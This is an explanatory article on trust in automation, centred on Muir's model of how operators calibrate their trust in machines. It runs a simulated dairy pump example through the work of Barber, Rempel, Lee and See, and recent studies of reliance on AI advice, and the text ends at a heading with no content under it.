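# Trust in automation and Muir's model of how operators calibrate their trust in machines

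## Operators, automation and what it means to trust a machine

Trust in automation is a person's attitude towards a machine that does part of their work. It is how far they expect the machine to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose if it fails. Researchers in human factors, the field concerned with fitting people and equipment to each other, began studying it in the 1980s, as computers took over the running of power stations, chemical plants and aircraft. Bonnie Muir, one of these researchers, published a model of it in 1987 and developed it further in 1994. She used theories of trust between people to explain how operators come to trust, distrust and overrule automatic machines. Researchers still test her model, lately on cars that partly drive themselves. Its underlying question is whether people trust a machine about as much as it deserves, which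 now comes up again with AI systems that give advice.

### The pump and its supervisor

Muir and her colleague Neville Moray ran their best-known experiment, published in 1996, on a simulated dairy plant. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant to repeat their work. Raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it on to a heater. Milk that comes out at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurized and runs into the output vat. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the first vat. The operator's job is to pasteurize as much milk as possible. They have to adjust the heating themselves, but they can run the pump automatically or manually. In automatic mode, a controller matches the pump's rate to the flow of milk coming into the plant. In manual mode, the operator types in a target rate.

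Leaving the pump on automatic frees the operator to look after the heater, but it also exposes the milk to any fault in the controller. An operator who knew exactly how often the controller went wrong could work out which setting was better. Operators rarely know that, so they have to go by their impression of the pump.

The operator's job here is supervisory control, which means starting, monitoring and adjusting a process that otherwise runs automatically. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, break the work into a cycle of five steps: the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the result to plan better. Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a late passenger coming and presses the button that stops the doors from closing. The term comes from an analogy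 with managing people. A manager gives general directions, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the manager gets back a summary because, like the operator, they can't watch everything that happens below them.

By the early 1980s there were good reasons to doubt that people could do this job well. Bainbridge (1983) set out the most influential ones in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves operators mostly to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. Manual skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent months watching a screen may have only a beginner's skill when they take over. Yet a process that has gone wrong usually takes more skill to control than one running normally. Operators who ran plants by hand used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get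 a feel for the process, but operators who take over in an emergency don't have time to do this.

Monitoring the system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her most serious objection is that if a plant installs a computer because it can weigh more variables than a person, and faster, then no person can check in real time that it is deciding correctly. Operators can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, which is why Bainbridge called monitoring them "an impossible task".

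She was not writing about trust, but her argument leaves open how people who cannot verify what a machine is doing should decide whether to leave it alone. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that gave the field most of its present vocabulary, argues that the main function of trust is to guide people's use of a machine when it is too complex for them to understand completely.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had been working towards the same point from the user's side. In *Automation as alien* (2014) he looked back on his 1980 article on how computers alienate the people who work with them. Users often did not understand what the automation was doing or why, and did not quite trust it. Yet the same users sometimes trusted it too much, expecting it to know more than it did.

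Sheridan chaired the 1983 workshop that led to the volume he edited with Hennessy, and Moray was among the nine experts who attended. Its few pages on trust read like a research plan for the next decade. An operator who fails to see that a system is trustworthy may waste time checking its low-level functions, and beyond some point will prefer to do the whole task by hand. Some operators step in too rarely because the system has always done well, and others too often because it has failed before. Sheridan and Hennessy expected trust to become more appropriate with time if the system gave reasonable feedback. If it did not, they wanted its performance made "more transparent". They cautioned that transparency would not necessarily produce more trust, and they knew of novices who handed a task to a computer algorithm despite evidence in front of them that they did it better and faster themselves.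 They wrote that the field lacked a theory of trust in supervisory control, and Muir's first paper appeared three years later.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Sheridan and Hennessy were right to separate what a machine can do from what people believe about it. But their statement from the workshop that the perception of trustworthiness, and not actual trustworthiness, "determines operator behavior" is too strong, because people also use machines they distrust and leave alone machines they trust.

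Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She used the example to argue that minding an automatic plant is both boring and responsible, and gives operators no chance to keep up the skills on which their status rests. The operators may have trusted the controller and switched to manual because they wanted something to do.

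Trust is distinct from trustworthiness and reliance. Trustworthiness is what the machine can in fact be counted on to do, whatever anyone believes. Trust is an attitude, and reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the pump on automatic or following a piece of advice. Earlier writers on trust between people disagreed about where to draw these lines. Some defined trust as an expectation about what another party would do, others as a willingness to be vulnerable to that party, and a few as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See's definition is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. According to Jieun Lee, nearly every study of trust in automation since then has used that definition.

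They justified it with a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. In the dairy, an operator watches the pump keep to the right rate for an hour and comes to believe that it is steady. That belief leads to a favourable attitude, which is trust. The operator then intends to leave the pump on automatic during the next run, and does so when the run starts. Other influences can affect each step, especially the last, because people act on their intentions only as far as circumstances allow.

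Suppose that the operator has seen the automatic pump drift several times and trusts it very little. The milk in the heater is approaching 85 degrees, and bringing the temperature down takes all of the operator's attention. The operator has no time to type in pump settings, so the pump stays on automatic. A log of the controls would show several minutes of reliance on the automatic pump, even though the operator trusted it no more than before. Operators may also trust automation without using it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so isn't worth the effort. Self-confidence matters too, since an operator who trusts the automatic pump may trust their own manual control even more.

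*Show me the evidence* (2026) found only a loose connection between trust and reliance when people checked facts with the help of an AI system. Participants' ratings of their trust in the system correlated with their tendency to follow its recommendations at r = 0.425, so differences in rated trust accounted for about 18% of the differences in how readily people followed the advice (r² ≈ 0.18). Some of the remainder is probably error, because a few questionnaire items measure an attitude imperfectly. Even so, nobody could safely infer people's reliance from their rated trust, or the reverse.

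Trust and reliance can respond differently to the same intervention. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. The information helped users match their confidence to the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The review also reports that researchers still often confuse appropriate trust with appropriate reliance. This makes results hard to compare, because researchers may report a finding about trust when they measured only what people did.

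### When trust matches the machine

Designers want trust to be calibrated, meaning that a person's trust matches the machine's trustworthiness. Lee and See trace this idea to Muir's 1987 paper and to later work by John Lee and Moray. They present it as a graph with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis, the person's trust on the vertical axis, and a rising diagonal where the two match. People above the diagonal overtrust the machine, and people below it undertrust the machine, which Lee and See call "distrust". That word can mislead, because low trust is sometimes right. An operator who has almost no trust in a pump that fails every few minutes is well calibrated and sits near the bottom of the diagonal.

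The diagonal makes sense only if trust and capability share a scale, and they have no natural unit in common. When an operator rates their trust at 70 out of 100, it is not obvious what failure rate would make that rating correct. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking whether trust rises and falls with capability, but that is a different property from whether the two match.

That property is resolution, or how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an operator works with several pumps. The worst keeps to the right rate half the time, and the best almost always does, but the operator rates their trust in every pump between 70 and 75. Averaged over all the pumps, these ratings could look well calibrated. But the operator overtrusts the bad pumps and undertrusts the good ones, and the ratings barely help them decide which pump to watch. On the graph, a wide range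 of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust.

Specificity concerns what an operator's trust attaches to. An operator whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the pump's controller but doubt its display, or trust the pump but doubt the heater. When functional specificity is low, the operator has one level of trust for the whole plant, so a bad pump lowers their trust in everything else. Temporal specificity applies the same idea to time. Lee and See include in it both people's reactions to failures and the adjustments they ought to make when conditions change. If the pump works well with a slow flow of milk but poorly with a fast one, an operator whose trust is temporally specific will become warier as the flow increases, before anything has gone wrong.

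Observability, the extent to which a person can see what the machine is doing and how well, limits how specific their trust can be. An operator who learns only how much milk the plant produced in a shift cannot tell the pump's contribution from the heater's, or a good hour from a bad one. Seeing more may not improve an operator's judgment, though, and the novices who preferred the worse algorithm are a reason not to assume it will.

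Bad calibration matters because it affects what people do. The standard terms come from Parasuraman and Riley, who distinguished the misuse of automation from its disuse in 1997. Misuse is overreliance, as when an operator stops checking a machine that needs checking, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See write that overtrust leads to misuse and undertrust to disuse, and they cite real cases of each, including a cruise ship that ran aground and paper mills whose operators rejected automatic controllers. These are only tendencies, since the operator with the overheating milk overrelied on a pump without overtrusting it.

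People who are inclined to trust automation do not necessarily trust it too much. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to identify people with a strong general tendency towards complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, these people detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for the rest. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, but they leave this as a guess for others to test.

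False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they show why trust in a single alarm should be distinguished from trust in the detector. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who forget how rare the fault is that an alarm has to detect. If a detector catches every fault and gives a false alarm on only 1 per cent of healthy checks, and one check in a thousand involves a real fault, then a thousand checks will produce about ten false alarms and one true one. An operator is therefore right to doubt any given alarm, but one who decides the detector is worthless and switches it off has undertrusted a device that never misses a fault.

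### Advice that comes with an explanation

Someone who takes advice from an AI system is in much the same position as the operator at the pump. They can accept the advice or do the job themselves, and they usually cannot check everything the system did to produce it. Many designers have responded by adding explanations of why the system produced its output, with the same hope that Sheridan and Hennessy placed in transparency. But an explanation can also persuade people to trust advice whether or not it deserves trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI without improving the joint decisions of person and system. In other work, citations raised trust even when the cited material weakly supported the answer.

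People can follow correct advice more often without getting better at recognising bad advice. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct AI advice 69.9 per cent of the time without explanations and 74.6 per cent of the time with them, a real gain. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be chance. If the explanations had helped people recognise bad advice, the override rate should have risen. A slightly greater willingness to accept whatever the system told them could have produced much the same numbers.

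## Muir's model of trust and its calibration

Sheridan and Hennessy had found that the study of supervisory control lacked a theory of trust, and Muir set out to supply one from research on trust between people. The sociologist Bernard Barber had described in 1983 what people expect of each other when they trust. In 1985 the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna described how trust grows within couples. Muir combined the two accounts and applied them to machines. Her 1987 paper dealt with decision aids, programs that recommend a course of action and leave the choice to the user, and she described the model at greater length in 1994. Mehrotra and colleagues put the 1987 paper at the start of research on calibrating trust. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review for the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, traces experiments on trust in human-machine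 systems back to Muir's doctoral work in Moray's group at Toronto.

### Barber's three expectations

Barber's most general form of trust is the expectation that "the natural and the moral social orders" will persist, a definition that *Illustrating different applications of the concept of trust* takes from his book. People hardly notice they have this trust. Someone who books an operation for next month, for example, assumes that anaesthetics will still work and that the hospital staff won't rob patients while they sleep.

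Barber added two narrower expectations of particular people. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) gives his phrase for the first, "technically competent role performance". A patient, for example, expects a surgeon to operate well. This competence may involve expert knowledge, technical facility or everyday routine performance. The second is fiduciary responsibility, the expectation that people who have a duty to put someone else's interests before their own will do so. A very skilled surgeon might still recommend an operation because it pays well. The patient can't judge whether the operation is necessary, so has to rely on the surgeon's sense of duty. Responsibility therefore matters most when one party has much more knowledge or power than the other.

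An operator whose computer decides faster than anyone can check is in a similar position to the patient. But a pump has no interests to set aside, so Muir had to decide what responsibility could mean for a pump. According to Jieun Lee, Muir took it to be an expectation about human motives. Suppose that a dairy's managers tune the pump controller to save electricity, while the operators earn a bonus for every litre of milk they pasteurize. The controller does what the managers intended well, so an operator has no reason to doubt its competence, but may trust it less because it was tuned for the managers' goal and not the operator's.

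Muir defined trust as the expectation, held by one member of a system, that the natural and moral orders will persist, and that another member, which may be a machine, will do its technical job competently and meet its responsibilities. Because an expectation can be wrong, an operator's trust may not match what the machine can do. Lee and See later defined trust as the attitude that follows from such an expectation, which they would call a belief.

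### How trust grows between partners

Rempel, Holmes and Zanna defined trust broadly, as a general expectation about how likely certain future events are. Forty years later, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel pointed out that this definition lets people trust almost anything, and his examples include computers and self-driving cars. Muir's application of the definition to a pump therefore fits it, though trust in a pump may not develop the way trust in a partner does.

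In this theory, trust develops in three stages. The first is predictability, which concerns a partner's particular acts. If Anna's boyfriend has always phoned when he said he would, she expects him to phone tonight. The second is dependability, which concerns his dispositions. After a while Anna stops keeping count and concludes that he keeps his promises. She learns most about his dependability when she has something to lose if he lets her down. The third is faith, which concerns his motives. Eventually Anna may feel sure that he would look after her if she fell seriously ill, although she never has. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* notes that predictability and dependability rest on past experience, whereas faith goes beyond the available evidence.

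Rempel, Holmes and Zanna expected a trusting person to overlook a lot. One dependability item in their questionnaire for measuring these stages asks whether people believe their partner's excuses even when the excuses sound rather unlikely. That may be a reasonable way to treat a partner with a good record. The equivalent for a pump is less clear, but it might be an operator who sees a strange reading and assumes that it has a harmless explanation.

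The order of the stages was Muir's most distinctive borrowing and the part of the theory with the least evidence. The 1985 study, a survey of established couples, supported the idea that predictability, dependability and faith are distinct components of trust. Of the three, faith had the strongest correlation with love and happiness. But a single survey of people already together cannot show which component came first. Rempel now describes the study as "seriously under-powered" and its results as preliminary, and writes that there is still little research on how trust develops.

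He did publish one study of change over time, with Paul Miller in 2004, using data that covered two years. The best predictor of whether trust rose or fell was whether people credited their partner with good motives even when they thought the partner had behaved badly. The bad behaviour itself mattered less than how people interpreted it. This finding is hard to apply to Muir's model, because when the pump runs at the wrong rate, the operator has no one's motives to interpret, except perhaps those of the people who built it.

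### The crossed table, worked through for a pump

In 1994 Muir crossed the two theories in a table, which Jieun Lee reproduces. Barber's expectations form the rows, and the stages of Rempel, Holmes and Zanna form the columns. In shortened form, it looks like this:

| Expectation | Predictability (of acts) | Dependability (of dispositions) | Faith (in motives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence of the natural order | Events obey natural laws, and human life has survived | Nature and human survival are lawful | Natural laws will stay constant, and human life will survive |
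| Persistence of the moral order | People and computers act decently | They are decent by nature | They will go on being decent |
| Technical competence | The machine's behaviour is predictable | The machine is dependable by nature | It will go on being dependable |
| Fiduciary responsibility | The machine consistently behaves responsibly | It is responsible by nature | It will go on being responsible |

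Operators in a dairy mostly take persistence for granted. The operator has seen milk pasteurize at 70 degrees on every run, takes this to be a fact about milk, and assumes it will stay true. The row on the moral order is odder, since Muir wrote of computers as well as people being decent. For the pump, that row might cover the assumption that nobody has tampered with the controller or falsified its readings.

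Operators do most of their learning in the row for technical competence. They first notice that the pump speeds up whenever more milk flows into the plant. After seeing this often enough, they conclude that it is a good pump. Muir adapted dependability at this stage, changing it from trusting a partner as a person, rather than counting their acts, to relying on the whole machine rather than on particular components. Faith applies when the plant is about to take on a new supplier whose milk will arrive faster than the pump has ever handled. The operator expects the pump to keep up, despite having no record of it working at that rate.

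Trust in the controller's responsibility develops in the same way. Over many runs, the operator finds that the controller's choices favour output over saving electricity. They conclude that somebody set it up to serve the people who run the plant. They then expect this to remain true after the next software update, even though it will come from engineers they have never met.

The competence row has a flaw, though. Its cells repeat the column headings, as if a predictable machine were a competent one. A pump that always runs exactly 10 per cent too slow is a bad pump, but it is perfectly predictable, and the operator can even allow for it by turning down the heat. Rempel came across the same problem with people, since it makes sense to say that you can trust your enemy to harm you. He solved it by separating distrust, in which someone confidently expects a bad outcome, from low trust, in which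 they have no idea what to expect. An operator would therefore distrust the slow pump, and would have low trust in one that ran too slow on some days and too fast on others. (Distrust of the slow pump is not "distrust" in Lee and See's sense, because the operator is right about it.) Muir's predictability supports trust only if the operator wants the behaviour they can foresee.

Another difficulty concerns calibration. From left to right in the table, trust becomes more general, moving from single acts to the whole machine and then to situations that haven't arisen. Lee and See's functional specificity instead requires operators to judge parts of the machine separately, such as the pump's controller and its display. An operator with mature trust, as Muir describes it, might be slow to notice that one part of a good machine has become unreliable.

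### Skill, rules and knowledge

Machines are often good at some things and bad at others, so a single expectation of competence is too coarse. Muir divided it using three kinds of human behaviour that Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, had distinguished in 1983. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and practised, like steering a car along an empty road. Rule-based behaviour applies a known procedure to a familiar situation, like stopping at a red light. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how things work when no rule fits. The three kinds correspond roughly to Barber's everyday routine performance, technical facility and expert knowledge.

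Suppose a decision aid recommends drug doses. Reading the patient's weight and doing the arithmetic corresponds to skill, and halving the dose for patients with weak kidneys is a rule. A patient with a combination of illnesses that the program's designers never thought of calls for knowledge, which a program made up of rules lacks. The doctor could be right to trust the program with the arithmetic and the kidney adjustment but wrong to trust it with this patient.

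People may easily make this mistake because human abilities tend to occur together. A pharmacist who can reason about a strange case can nearly always handle routine ones too, and years of faultless routine work are at least some evidence of wider understanding, though in a machine they may be no evidence of it. The division also shows that faith can be risky, because faith concerns situations the user has not yet seen, which are the most likely to need knowledge-based behaviour. A doctor who has reached the stage of faith by watching a program apply its rules well may therefore be relying on an ability the program doesn't have.

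### The predictions

Muir expected trust in an unfamiliar machine to develop in the same order as trust in a partner: predictability first, then dependability, then faith. The order describes what trust depends on at each stage, so operators may still have some faith in the machine on their first day. Researchers can test this by asking operators at several points to rate the machine's predictability and dependability, their faith in it, and their overall trust in it. If Muir was right, differences in overall trust should follow predictability ratings early on and faith ratings much later. When she and Moray ran the test in 1996, they found the reverse order, with faith first and predictability last.

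She also expected competence to matter more than responsibility. The dairy shows why this is plausible. An operator can see whether the pump is doing its job, while nothing in an ordinary shift raises the question of whose interests it serves. Persistence could hardly explain much either, since the laws of nature are the same for a good pump as for a bad one. Muir and Moray compared competence and responsibility with simple linear regression, which fits a straight line of the form

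trust = *a* + *b* × competence

to the operators' ratings, and another with responsibility in the place of competence. Here *a* is the level of trust the line gives when the competence rating is zero, and *b* is how much trust rises with each extra point of competence. The expectation whose line fits better comes closer to what operators mean when they say that they trust the pump.

The last prediction connects trust with what operators do. According to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, the main hypothesis in the earliest work on trust in automation was that trust affects when supervisors intervene. The same work also proposed that the quality of the automation influences trust. If both are right, an operator who notices the pump starting to drift will trust it less and switch to manual control. An operator who doesn't notice the drift will trust the pump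 as much as before, which is a failure of calibration. Calibration hasn't failed if the operator notices and trusts the pump less but, like the operator with the overheating milk, is too busy to switch.

### From seeing the machine to trusting it

Muir defined predictability, according to Jieun Lee, as the perceived consistency of a machine's actions in a given situation. To judge it, the operator has to see the situation as well as the actions. Suppose the pump suddenly drops from 50 litres a minute to 30. This looks like a fault unless the operator can also see that the flow of milk into the plant has just fallen to 30, in which case the pump has done exactly what it should. Since operators usually see both the pump's actions and the situation through a display, a faulty display can make a good pump look erratic.

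The operator also needs some idea of what the pump ought to do next, so that they can compare its behaviour with it. Sheridan proposed seven attributes of trust in 1988, which *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* lists as reliability, robustness, familiarity, understandability, explication of intention, usefulness and dependence. Understandability and explication of intention (the machine making plain what it is about to do) help the operator form this expectation. If a pump signals that it is about to slow down, the operator can check a few seconds later whether it did. Muir's table has no row for either attribute. In her model they would be ways to judge a machine, while reliability would be part of what the operator is judging.

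An operator needs many checks to establish how reliable a machine is. If a pump runs at the wrong rate on 5 per cent of checks, and the checks are independent, the chance that it passes 60 in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. An operator who has seen 60 good checks therefore has fair grounds for thinking that the pump fails less than 5 per cent of the time. But a pump that fails 1 per cent of checks would pass all 60 more than half the time (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55), so the operator can't yet tell it from a perfect one. It would take about 300 good checks to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out a rate of one in a thousand.

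Even these figures assume that conditions stay the same. From three thousand checks with milk flowing slowly, the operator may learn very little about what happens when it flows fast. To judge the machine dependable, and not just its acts predictable, the operator needs to have seen it in varied and demanding conditions, much as Anna learns most about her boyfriend when she has something to lose.

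Faith also has to go beyond observation, because every record is finite and lies in the past, while the operator must decide now whether to leave the pump on automatic for a run that may differ from all the earlier ones. An operator who refused to go beyond the evidence would have to switch to manual every time something new came up. The operator can still have better or worse reasons for their faith. For example, they may know how the controller works or how thoroughly the manufacturer tested it.

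Research on couples also suggests that strong trust changes how people react to bad evidence. In 1989, Holmes and Rempel published an experiment in which 82 couples discussed a difficult issue in their relationship. Beforehand, a third of them recalled a time when their partner had responded to their needs, a third recalled a time when their partner had disappointed them, and the rest thought about the issue. Afterwards they watched a recording of the discussion and rated the moments that had affected them. High-trust couples gave the most positive ratings after recalling a disappointment. Rempel's explanation is that they fit bad experiences into a broadly positive view of the relationship. This may be good for a marriage, but an operator who felt more positive about the pump after a fault would be overtrusting it. If trust in machines does mature into something like faith between partners,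 the most experienced operators could be the least likely to become alarmed when a machine fails.

"Observability" is a gloss on this part of the theory, not one of the model's terms. It does not appear in the headings or cells of Muir's table, and the closest of her 1987 recommendations is about the user's ability to perceive a decision aid's trustworthiness. The gloss is fair as long as it covers the situation and the result as well as the machine's action. In the theory, observation helps the operator judge whether the machine behaves consistently and well, so making the pump easier to see should raise trust in a good pump and lower it in a bad one. An experiment that gives people a clearer view of a good machine, and finds that they trust it more, has tested only half of this prediction. Researchers also need to test whether a clearer view of a bad machine lowers trust in it.

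### Calibrating a user to a decision aid

Muir's 1987 paper turned the theory into advice for people who design decision aids. She made four recommendations:

1. Improve users' ability to perceive the aid's trustworthiness.
2. Modify their criterion of trustworthiness, meaning the standard that they expect an aid to meet.
3. Enhance their ability to allocate functions, meaning to decide which tasks go to the aid and which they keep.
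4. Identify the sources of poor calibration, and address them selectively.

The order makes sense given what users do when they receive a recommendation. They form an impression of how trustworthy the aid is, compare it with some standard, and then accept the advice or make the decision themselves, and any of these steps can go wrong.

To improve perception, Muir suggested training users in how the aid works and designing it to make its decisions more transparent. A doctor who learns in training that the dosing program ignores interactions between drugs knows about one type of failure before seeing it. A screen that lists the measurements behind today's recommendation lets the doctor spot that one is out of date. Neither the training nor the screen shows how often the program is right. For that, the doctor needs to find out what happened to the patients, which may take weeks, and the person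 who accepted the advice may never hear the outcome.

A user can have an accurate impression of an aid and still hold it to the wrong standard. Muir recommended making the aid's limits clear and showing users how reliable it is, so that they have realistic expectations. Suppose the dosing program is right in 90 cases out of 100, and the doctor alone would be right in 80. A doctor who rejects the program because it makes mistakes will make ten more errors per hundred patients than one who always follows it. European air traffic controllers seem to have avoided this mistake with a system that warns them when two aircraft may be about to come too close. They knew it had reliability problems but came to accept and rely on it. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* concludes that controllers will trust automation if they understand its limitations and can clearly see its benefits. This agrees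 with Muir's advice, but the review's evidence here is a survey of attitudes, which cannot show that understanding the limits led controllers to accept the system.

The recommendation about allocating functions has more to do with reliance than with trust. Muir wanted the human to have considerably more control and authority than the machine over decisions about the task. Users need that authority to act on their judgement. A doctor who rightly doubts a recommendation, for example, needs to be able to override it without lengthy paperwork. But if users are wrong about when the aid fails, making it easier to overrule will produce more wrong decisions, so this recommendation depends on the work on perception and standards having succeeded.

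Muir's advice to address poor calibration selectively is perhaps the most useful of the four, because people can undertrust the same aid for different reasons. One doctor believes that the dosing program makes more mistakes than it does, and would change their mind if they saw its record. A colleague knows the record but thinks that no program should ever get a dose wrong. A third person accepts that the program is accurate but suspects that the hospital bought it to cut spending on drugs. More statistics on accuracy won't reassure the third person, whose doubts are about responsibility. All three might give the program the same low score if a researcher asked only how much they trusted it. Muir's table can help the researcher find out which expectation has failed, whether or not trust passes through its columns in the order she predicted.

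In 1994 she advised organisations to introduce automation carefully and minimise early errors, because distrust is hard to overcome once it has formed, especially after a trusted system has failed. Her model helps explain why early errors matter. If new users judge a machine mainly by its record, one error in the first five attempts is a fifth of their evidence, while one error in five hundred barely counts. Distrust also tends to persist because people stop using the machine. An operator who has given up on the automatic pump and runs it by hand no longer sees what the automatic controller would do, so they can't find out that somebody has fixed it.

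This advice partly conflicts with the aim of calibration. A hospital could keep early errors down by trying the dosing program only on simple cases for the first few months. Doctors would get used to a program that was almost never wrong, then start using it on patients for whom it was often wrong. A few difficult cases at the start, with a warning that the program might get them wrong, would have prepared the doctors better.

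## Later theories and objections to the model

Lee and See kept Muir's idea that trust can rest on several kinds of evidence, but dropped the fixed order in which people were supposed to acquire it. Their reason was that couples usually get to know each other before either has much reason for faith, whereas operators often read what a machine is for before they have seen it run.

### Three bases in place of three stages

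Lee and See sorted the information that can support trust into three bases, which John Lee and Moray first distinguished in 1992. Performance is what the machine does and how well it has done it so far. Process is how the machine works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. An operator who has watched the pump keep up with the milk for a month knows about its performance. If they also know that the controller measures the incoming flow and sets the pump to match, they know about its process. If they read in the manual that the makers designed it for flows of up to 60 litres a minute, they learn about its purpose.

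Lee and See matched the bases to more than a dozen earlier theories. One came from Shoshana Zuboff, who studied operators adapting to computerised plants in the 1980s. Their trust depended first on trial and error, then on understanding the technology, and finally on faith. The main correspondences are these:

| Basis | Rempel, Holmes and Zanna | Barber | Zuboff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (what it does) | Predictability | Competence | Trial and error |
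| Process (how it works) | Dependability | Persistence | Understanding |
| Purpose (why it exists) | Faith | Responsibility | Leap of faith |

Whether predictability belongs under performance or process is open to dispute. Lee and See put it under performance when they discuss Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, but under process when they classify a 1967 study by Jennings. They also put consistency, which is how Muir defined predictability, under process. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, compared Muir and Moray's terms with his own seven attributes. He paired predictability with understandability, since users who understand how a machine works can foresee what it will do. Lee and See treat understandability as process. He paired dependability with usefulness, which sounds more like performance. Sheridan admitted that one could argue that the two sets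 of terms don't quite correspond.

The disagreement affects what a rating means. If a hospital adds explanations to its dosing program and doctors then rate the program as more predictable, they may have learned how it works, or they may have decided that it makes fewer mistakes. An explanation of a single dose could well teach them how the program works, but it contains hardly any evidence about how often the program makes mistakes.

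Lee and See also change the meaning of faith by equating it with benevolence, whereas Muir's table had a separate cell for faith in a machine's competence. An operator who expects the pump to keep up with a new supplier's faster-flowing milk is relying on its competence, not on anyone's goodwill. Information about purpose can still help, because an operator who learns that the designers built the pump for such flows has a reason for faith that the pump's record can't supply.

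In Lee and See's revision, trust depends on whatever information people have. This explains why Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust on faith first and predictability last. The operators had read a description of what the automation was for, so they had information about its purpose before they had any about its performance. Lee and See compare this with temporary work groups, whose members have to trust each other before anyone has a track record.

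Lee and See's theory allows any order, but it can be tested if researchers control the information operators receive. Without that control, it could explain every result. One group could read the manual before touching the pump, while another starts on a running pump with no manual. The first group's trust should then rest initially on purpose, and the second group's on performance. If both groups began with faith, Lee and See would be wrong as well.

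People also use one basis of trust to fill gaps in another. An operator who sees the pump respond smoothly may infer that its algorithm is sound, and then that its designers understood dairies. Lee and See expect trust to be sturdier when it rests on several bases than on one, and to suffer when those bases conflict. They cite research on managers in which a mismatch between stated intentions and actions was particularly damaging.

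### Reasoning, reputation and feeling

Lee and See also described three ways people turn information into trust. On the analytic route, people reason about the evidence, as when an operator works out what 60 good checks prove about a pump. On the analogical route, they rely on rules, reputation or the category the machine belongs to. On the affective route, they respond emotionally when the machine meets or violates their expectations. Lee and See liken analytic trust to Rasmussen's knowledge-based behaviour and analogical trust to his rule-based behaviour. Muir had used Rasmussen's categories to classify a machine's abilities, whereas Lee and See apply them to how the operator judges the machine.

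Much of Lee and See's evidence suggests that people calculate less than a designer might hope. In an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. The evidence on emotion comes mostly from outside automation. In gambling experiments, healthy players showed a bodily stress response to risky options and began to avoid them before they could identify them as risky. Patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes, who could still reason normally, played much worse. These results show that feelings can guide choices under uncertainty, but they don't establish how much feelings guide an operator at a pump.

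One of Zuboff's operators had judged his boiler by its sounds, its smells and the colour of the fire, and he felt uncomfortable once computerisation had moved him away from them. A display could have given him every reading he needed and still left him uneasy. Muir's advice to train users and make an aid's decisions more transparent mainly serves the analytic route. If Lee and See are right that feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse, an operator may interpret accurate information about a machine to suit the trust they already have.

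### Trust that experience with the machine does not explain

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed 127 experiments from 101 papers published since 2002 and sorted the variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust comes from what the person knows of the particular system. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* (Pak and colleagues, 2017) summarises dispositional trust as influenced by internal factors, such as age and culture, and situational trust as influenced by external factors, such as the type of task.

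Two experiments that Lee and See describe illustrate the outer layers. Riley found that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Kantowitz and colleagues gave drivers a navigation aid that made errors. The errors gave drivers much the same evidence about the aid wherever they drove, but their trust fell further in a city they knew, where they were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one.

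Muir's three stages belong to learned trust, so her model can't explain why two operators who have watched the same pump for the same month trust it differently. Disposition should matter most at the start, when people have little else to go on, but Lee and See describe how its effects could last. A slightly more trusting operator leaves the pump on automatic, sees it work and trusts it more, while a slightly warier colleague switches to manual and learns nothing about the controller. After a month, their learned trust differs widely.

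Hoff and Bashir's layers mainly classify influences on trust and do not replace Muir's account of what operators learn. Pak and colleagues point out that such theories barely address whether people trust automation differently in different domains.

### Machines without motives

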